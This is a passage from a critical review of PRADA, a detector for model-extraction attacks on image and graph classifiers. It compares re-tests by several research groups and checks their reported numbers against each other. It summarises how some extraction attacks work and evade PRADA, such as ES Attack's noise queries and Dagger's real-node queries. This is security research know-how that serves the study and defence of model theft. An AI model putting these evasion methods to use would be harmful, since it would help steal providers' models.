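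On the digit model, PRADA did only a little better than guessing against an attack that produced an almost perfect copy. On the CIFAR-10 model it did worse than guessing, so honest queries tended to look more suspicious than the attacker's. In the plotted example, however, the attacker had the lower $W$ and so looked more suspicious, most likely because a single pair of clients doesn't represent the whole comparison. The 50.0% for the clothing model may be a default value, since Mei and colleagues also report exactly 50.00% for PRADA on that model under a second measure, where its other results are all at least 79%.

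The flower model is a clear exception and CIFAR-100 is a partial one, since PRADA beat the confidence check on both. Mei and colleagues don't explain why. The flower collection has only 1,360 images in total, so the honest queries came from a small sample. I put less weight on that result than on the others.

Their second set of tests suggests that a high score may say more about the honest clients than about the attack. They kept the Fashion-MNIST queries to the digit model the same and changed only the honest traffic, which now came from the USPS digits:

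| Honest client sends | PRADA's AUROC |
|---|---|
| all ten digits | 34.8% |
| seven of the digits | 56.9% |
| three of the digits | 96.9% |

PRADA went from worse than guessing to nearly perfect although the attack stayed the same. One possible reason is that pooling distances from fewer classes gives a more regular distribution, which would raise $W$ for the honest client. The pattern was less clear in a similar test on the CIFAR-10 model, where the scores were 91.3% with nine classes of honest pictures, 69.4% with seven and 97.5% with three. A provider can't choose which classes its customers photograph, so it can't rely on the favourable cases.

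The target is often unsure about pictures that don't suit its task. The success of the confidence check on digits and CIFAR-10 shows that this can help reveal an attack, but PRADA doesn't use it. Mei and colleagues' detector checks whether the pictures suit the task. For each class, it compares the mean and spread of the target's features for a client's latest queries with those for the training data. Its AUROC was at least 97.9% on all five models. But it assumes that honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do, which Juuti and colleagues set out to avoid assuming.

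### A claim without a test

Pal and colleagues also state that PRADA cannot detect attacks that use images from outside the target's task. They cite Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief, an earlier attack that all four of them worked on, which picks the most informative images from a public collection. They didn't run PRADA in their own experiments, so their claim is an inference from how PRADA works. The measurements on digits and CIFAR-10 support the claim better than those on flowers.

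They call this class of attack the "most potent", but their results only partly support that. The table compares an ActiveThief attack with the attack by Papernot and colleagues, each using 100,000 queries, on the copy's accuracy and how often its adversarial examples transfer to the target.

| Target | Accuracy, natural images | Accuracy, Papernot and colleagues | Transfer, natural images | Transfer, Papernot and colleagues |
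|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 80.8% | 84.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Traffic signs | 84.5% | 90.4% | 94.0% | 80.8% |
| House numbers | 82.5% | 71.1% | 92.6% | 82.3% |

Natural images gave the more accurate copy only for house numbers, although they gave better adversarial examples on all three models. (These accuracies come from the appendix. The main text gives higher ones for natural images, but they are identical to the appendix's transfer rates, so someone probably copied the wrong column.)

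### The authors' reply

Juuti and colleagues cite Knockoff Nets in the final version of the PRADA paper, but their threat model gives the attacker only a few natural samples, which excludes that attack. Asokan's group later wrote that PRADA was not designed for Knockoff Nets and doesn't generalise to it.

This seems a fair reply to anyone who treats the miss as a failure of the original experiments. It is a less convincing defence of the threat model, which assumes that an attacker lacks natural data. The group later abandoned that assumption, calling it unrealistic in the same paper because public research datasets, search engines and data vendors all supply natural data.

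One response to this weakness is a second kind of detector, which examines each image by itself. It is a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet, with its weights kept fixed and its last layer replaced by a logistic regression that predicts whether an image belongs to the target's task. The new layer was trained on the target's own training images and 90,000 ImageNet pictures. The attacker's queries were 10,000 other ImageNet pictures, and then 20,000 pictures from OpenImages.

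| Target's task | ImageNet queries flagged | OpenImages queries flagged | Honest queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Everyday objects | 63% | 61% | 56% to 59% |

The detector works on narrow tasks but fails on everyday objects, which is unsurprising because many of those categories also occur in ImageNet. The group judged it unsuitable for deployment on everyday objects. Pal and colleagues object that the method assumes access to the attacker's dataset. However, the detector did about as well on OpenImages pictures, which it had never seen, and this answers much of their objection.

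The detector doesn't need to store earlier queries, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. But any honest query can trigger a false alarm. At the 93% acceptance rate for birds, a customer who sends 5,000 bird photographs would have about 350 of them flagged. These false alarms matter a good deal if the server returns wrong answers to flagged queries. In the group's test of that response, the server shuffled the probabilities for flagged queries, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 18.8% for the copy of the sign model and from 88.2% to 2.9% for the copy of the CIFAR-10 model. The test assumed that the detector caught all of the attacker's queries.

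The benign queries in these experiments came from the same datasets as the target models' training data. The results therefore don't show whether PRADA would wrongly flag customers who submit real images unlike that data, even though it was designed not to flag them.

VarDetect, a detector by Pal and colleagues, compares a client's last 100 queries with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. In their tests on traffic signs, a threshold of 0.25 raised an alarm for honest clients who sent kinds of sign missing from the training set. At 0.5 these clients passed and the natural-image attack still raised an alarm, but at 1.0 the attack passed too. A provider would have to find a threshold that separates the two without knowing in advance what its customers or attackers will send.

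### When the attacker's images suit the task

Comparing queries with the training data helps only if the attacker's images look out of place. Asokan's group conceded that an attacker with a large supply of unlabelled images like the target's own would be "virtually undetectable". Their classifier would do no better than guessing, and they argued that the same is true of every method that looks for out-of-place queries. PRADA has this limit too, because if an attacker and an honest customer draw their images from the same source, their distances have the same distribution, and no threshold on $W$ can separate them.

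Mei and colleagues set this case aside because they argue that someone with enough images from the original distribution has no need to steal the model. That is true only if the images come with labels or labels are cheap. Retina scans, for example, must be graded before they can be used to train a classifier, and an attacker can get grades from the target model for a fraction of a cent each instead of paying a specialist. For specialised tasks, the attackers who are hardest to detect may therefore also have the most to gain.

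Asokan's group concluded that providers should put more effort into making stolen models recognisable. In one method, watermarking, the target model occasionally gives wrong answers that a copy will learn, so the owner can later query a suspect model and look for them. This works only if the thief opens the copy to public queries, and it doesn't prevent the copying.

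## What later papers found when they re-tested it

Besides the measurements by Mei and colleagues on natural images, four papers ran PRADA on attacks or data not tested in the original paper. One used synthetic digits made without any natural images, and three used models that work on networks of linked items. All four describe the second version of PRADA, with the normality test. Three of the four report that it failed, but their tests differ so much that the failures don't all show the same thing.

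### 300,000 digits made from noise

*ES Attack*, by Yuan and colleagues, describes a way to copy an image classifier without seed samples. The attacker first trains a substitute on the target's answers to random noise. In each later round, the attacker adjusts fresh noise slightly until the substitute gives it a chosen set of class probabilities, then sends the result to the target. On MNIST, the final substitute classified 92.0% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the target and 72.2% for a substitute trained on unadjusted noise.

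The paper ran PRADA on 300,000 images from the first five of the attack's 200 rounds, and PRADA flagged none of them. The paper doesn't give the detection threshold $\delta$, and it doesn't report running the same detector on benign digit images or on an attack that PRADA is known to catch, so the result doesn't rule out a broken detector.

The team says the distances between the images are "too small to be detected" because the images start from a normal distribution. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because $W$ doesn't change when every distance shrinks by the same factor. The distances probably weren't small, either. If every pixel is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, two 784-pixel images are about $\sqrt{2\times 784}=39.6$ apart on average, and the nearest of several thousand is about 36 away. By comparison, an all-black and an all-white image are 56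 apart on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

A better explanation is that the queries were still mostly noise. With the paper's settings, the adjustment can move each pixel by at most about 0.3, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The first round used no adjustment. PRADA was built to accept random-pixel images as honest traffic, and it also let through the 5,000 random inputs at the start of the attack based on the work of Tramèr and colleagues.

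A rough calculation supports this. Most of the variation in a noise image's minimum distance comes from that image's own pixel values, whose squares add up over 784 independent terms. Such a sum is close to normal, so $W$ should be close to 1. The queries also never switch from natural to synthetic, so there is no mixture of long and short distances for the test to detect. If this is correct, no choice of $\delta$ would have helped, and the missing $\delta$ matters less than it would elsewhere.

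The test may still not show how PRADA would respond to the whole attack. The full attack makes around 120 million queries over 200 rounds, or 600,000 per round, but the test used only 60,000 per round. The test probably left out the flipped, shifted or noisier copies that the attack makes of each image, since the attack trains on every batch ten times. Some of those copies would be much closer to their originals than two unrelated noise images are to each other, and PRADA might have reacted to them.

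Pricing and query limits are also simpler defences against this attack than PRADA. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the full run on MNIST would cost about $30,000 at Amazon's prices, and any limit on queries per account would interrupt it.

### What a query is on a graph

The other three papers tested PRADA on graph neural networks. A graph here is a set of items, called nodes, joined by links. In Cora, a standard example, the nodes are 2,708 research papers and the links are citations. The model assigns each paper to one of seven subjects, using the words in that paper and in the papers linked to it.

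PRADA needs a distance between queries, and it isn't obvious how to define one on a graph. In a citation graph, two papers can contain nearly the same words but cite different work, and the model may classify them differently for that reason. A distance based only on the words would miss this, while including the links would require deciding how much a missing citation counts relative to a missing word. The PRADA paper suggests measures for images, audio and malware, so a provider with a graph model would have to choose its own.

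None of the three papers explains its choice of distance when describing its PRADA set-up. *Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) took its settings from *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose list of settings gives the detection threshold only as "method default". *ATOM* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used the PRADA team's public code, which was written for image experiments. This makes it hard to tell whether a poor result on a graph comes from the normality test or from an unsuitable distance.

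### Flagging sequences of graph queries

Cheng and colleagues proposed their own detector, also called ATOM, which processes a client's queries in order with a recurrent neural network. They compared it with PRADA and other detectors on five graphs. The attackers chose which nodes to query using three published strategies for picking informative examples, with budgets of 35 to 500 queries. Each detector labeled a whole sequence of queries as an attack or as honest.

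The table gives recall and F1 scores. Recall is the share of attacks a detector flagged. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Graph | Nodes | PRADA recall | PRADA F1 | ATOM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 183 | 13.5% | 12.3% | 89.7% |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 17.5% | 19.0% | 81.5% |
| Cora | 2,708 | 14.6% | 11.2% | 86.9% |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 15.9% | 13.6% | 78.9% |
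| PubMed | 19,717 | 19.0% | 16.8% | 83.2% |

PRADA came last on every graph. VarDetect, the detector by Pal and colleagues, scored between 53% and 68% on F1.

Part of the reason is that many of the sequences were too short. PRADA doesn't run its test until it has more than 100 distances, so it can't flag a client who sends 35 or 70 queries. On Cora, a client whose queries reach all seven classes can't trigger an alarm before query 108. The attackers also knew at most 15% of the nodes in a graph and could query only those. That is 37 nodes on Wisconsin and 27 on Cornell, and Cornell's 27 is below the smallest budget in the experiment. By the published rules, PRADA should have raised no alarms on these two graphs. Either the experiment dropped the 100-distance minimum or the budgets worked differently from the description.

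A bigger problem is how the honest traffic was labelled. According to the appendix, the team labelled a sequence as an attack if it was long and produced a copy that agreed with the target more than 65% of the time, and as honest if it was short or produced a copy with less than 20% agreement. Many of the "honest" clients were therefore attackers who had failed or stopped early, and they chose their queries in the same way as the successful ones. PRADA looks for differences in how clients choose queries, and there may have been very little difference between these groups. ATOM learned from labelled examples of both groups, so it could use any difference between them, including length.

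The F1 score and recall also imply that roughly ten of every eleven PRADA alarms on Cora were false. Precision is $P=F_1R/(2R-F_1)$, where $R$ is recall, which gives about 9%. Unless honest sequences outnumbered attacks by about ten to one, PRADA did worse than flagging sequences at random. The paper says it added honest sequences for balance, so that ratio is unlikely. The threshold or the distance probably didn't suit the data, but the F1 score may also be an average over both classes, in which case this calculation doesn't apply.

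The paper says it tuned every baseline with the same number of trials, but it doesn't give the $\delta$ it chose. Its explanation is that PRADA assumes queries follow a normal distribution, which it considers unrealistic for attacks. This misreads the method, which assumes that the distances between an honest client's queries are normally distributed and makes no such assumption about attackers' queries.

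### An alarm that came too late to matter

Dagger is an attack on graph models that uses only real nodes, at most 5% of the graph, and receives only the predicted label. Its use of real nodes makes it more like the natural-image attacks than Jacobian augmentation. Song and colleagues avoided synthetic queries partly because they expected detectors to notice them.

The experiments tested the attack on four graphs and four kinds of graph neural network, with and without PRADA. The table shows fidelity averaged over the four kinds of network. Fidelity is the share of test nodes on which the copy and the target agree.

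| Graph | Queries | Fidelity, no defence | Fidelity, PRADA | Largest loss for one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 135 | 75.1% | 72.7% | 6.3 points |
| Computer | 687 | 83.8% | 83.2% | 2.3 points |
| PubMed | 985 | 92.8% | 92.5% | 0.5 points |
| Physics | 1,724 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 0.2 points |

In 12 of the 16 combinations, fidelity changed by less than one point. Song and colleagues conclude that PRADA "is ineffective". That seems right for the whole defence in this experiment, but the results are weaker evidence about the detector itself.

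Song and colleagues infer that PRADA raised no alarm at first, since the protected model's predictions matched the original's 100% of the time. But that figure comes from the initial evaluation of the model, before the attack began, and it counts in PRADA's favour because a provider wants a detector to leave ordinary test queries alone. PRADA did detect the attack once it was under way and began adding random noise to the answers, although Song and colleagues think this happened only after the attacker had collected enough clean answers.

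The paper doesn't say at which query the alarm came, which we need to know to judge the detector. The published rules put a limit on this only for Cora, where the earliest possible alarm is at query 108, when the attacker has already sent 80% of the 135 queries. On the larger graphs, PRADA could have run its first test within the first sixth of the queries, so a late alarm there would mean that $W$ stayed above $\delta$ for a long time, as we would expect from real nodes drawn from one source.

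Adding noise to the answers was also a weak response. An attacker who sees only the top label isn't affected by noise in the scores unless it changes which class ranks first. In *GraphIP-Bench*, adding noise to every answer on Cora, at the larger of two settings, left the model 79.2% accurate, compared with 79.6% when it returned unaltered labels. The paper doesn't give the size of the noise in the Dagger experiment, so that noise may have been stronger. Asokan's group shuffled the probabilities instead, which damaged the copies far more, but their test assumed that the detector caught every query.

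Blocking the client once PRADA raised its alarm would have been an even stronger defense, but it might not have been enough. On PubMed and Physics, the attack already did well with a budget of 1% of the nodes, or about 200 and 345 queries respectively, so PRADA would have had to raise its alarm before the client had made that many queries.

### The same defence, with opposite results

*GraphIP-Bench* tested twelve attacks and twelve defences on ten graphs, and it grouped PRADA with the defences that alter answers. It used one default setting for all ten graphs. For each graph, it reported the protected model's accuracy on test nodes, a measure of how much the defence harms honest customers.

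On six graphs PRADA left the benchmark's marker labels untouched. On the other four it changed many answers:

| Graph | Accuracy, unaltered labels | Accuracy, PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.6% | 40.2% |
| RomanEmpire | 42.7% | 19.7% |
| CoauthorCS | 88.1% | 75.0% |
| CoauthorPhysics | 89.5% | 83.4% |

False alarms caused these losses, since nobody was attacking the model when the benchmark measured them. PRADA lost the most accuracy on Cora, the smallest of the ten graphs, contrary to the benchmark's claim that it preserves accuracy on smaller graphs.

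The Cora result also contradicts the Dagger paper, where PRADA changed none of the predictions on Cora's test nodes, using settings that supposedly came from this benchmark. In the benchmark itself, PRADA changed enough predictions to halve the accuracy. The two papers disagree about the Physics graph in the same way. One difference is that Song and colleagues held out a tenth of the nodes for testing, about 270 on Cora, while the benchmark used the dataset's standard split, which has 1,000 test nodes. A longer run of queries gives $W$ more chances to fall below $\delta$. The two teams may also have sent the nodes to PRADA in a different order or trained the target differently.

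Whatever the cause, PRADA's effect on honest customers ranges from none to ruinous on the same graph, so it needs calibration before anyone can judge it. According to the benchmark, a detector can look good against copying just because it corrupts many of the answers given to honest users, and PRADA reduced the fidelity of copies but did a lot of harm to ordinary users.

### Which results can be compared

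Even where the papers use the same data, they measure different things.

| Study | Data | Queries | $\delta$ | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | MNIST | 300,000 | not given | images flagged |
| Cheng and colleagues | five graphs | 35 to 500 | not given | F1 and recall per query sequence |
| Song and colleagues | four graphs | 135 to 1,724 | default | quality of the copy |
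| *GraphIP-Bench* | ten graphs | test nodes | one default for all | accuracy for honest users |

None of the four papers describes setting $\delta$ from honest traffic on each dataset, which is the only calibration that Juuti and colleagues recommend. Even the digit and sign models in their own experiments needed different thresholds, so there is no particular reason to expect a threshold taken from either to work on a citation network. Mei and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring PRADA across all thresholds, so a badly chosen $\delta$ can't explain the poor results they found on digits and CIFAR-10.

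Recall depends on whether a study counts clients or queries. A detector that catches every attacker exactly halfway through the attack has a recall of 100% if the study counts clients and 50% if it counts queries. A 2026 replication on MNIST reported 100% precision and 46.2% recall when the attacker used one client, and found that detection depended on seeing the attacker's queries together. That recall is comparable to the 14.6% on Cora only if both studies count the same thing, and the honest traffic in the Cora test was unusual in any case.

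Most of these teams also had some reason to want PRADA to do badly, whereas its original authors had reason to want it to do well. An attack looks more serious if it gets past a known detector, and a new detector looks better beside a weak baseline. The second reason applies to the papers on ATOM, D-ADD, HODA, FDINet and SEAT, since each proposes a rival detector. SEAT keeps PRADA's idea of comparing a client's queries but, according to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, measures their similarity with a neural network trained on adversarial examples. This doesn't mean the results are wrong, but few of these teams had an incentive to spend time finding PRADA's best settings, and the missing thresholds suggest that some didn't.

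*GraphIP-Bench* has the least obvious stake in the result, but it isn't an independent check on the other graph studies. Two of its authors, Bolin Shen and Yushun Dong, also worked on ATOM, and the Dagger experiment borrowed its settings. The three graph papers are closer to one line of work than to three separate confirmations.

The result on noise images is probably the most trustworthy of the new ones, despite its thin reporting, because it agrees with what the original experiments found for random pixels and with how $W$ works. The graph results show that PRADA doesn't carry over to a new kind of data without more work, but they can't show whether that work would make it succeed.

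None of these studies tested PRADA on language model prompts. To use it there, a provider would first have to choose how to measure the distance between two texts.
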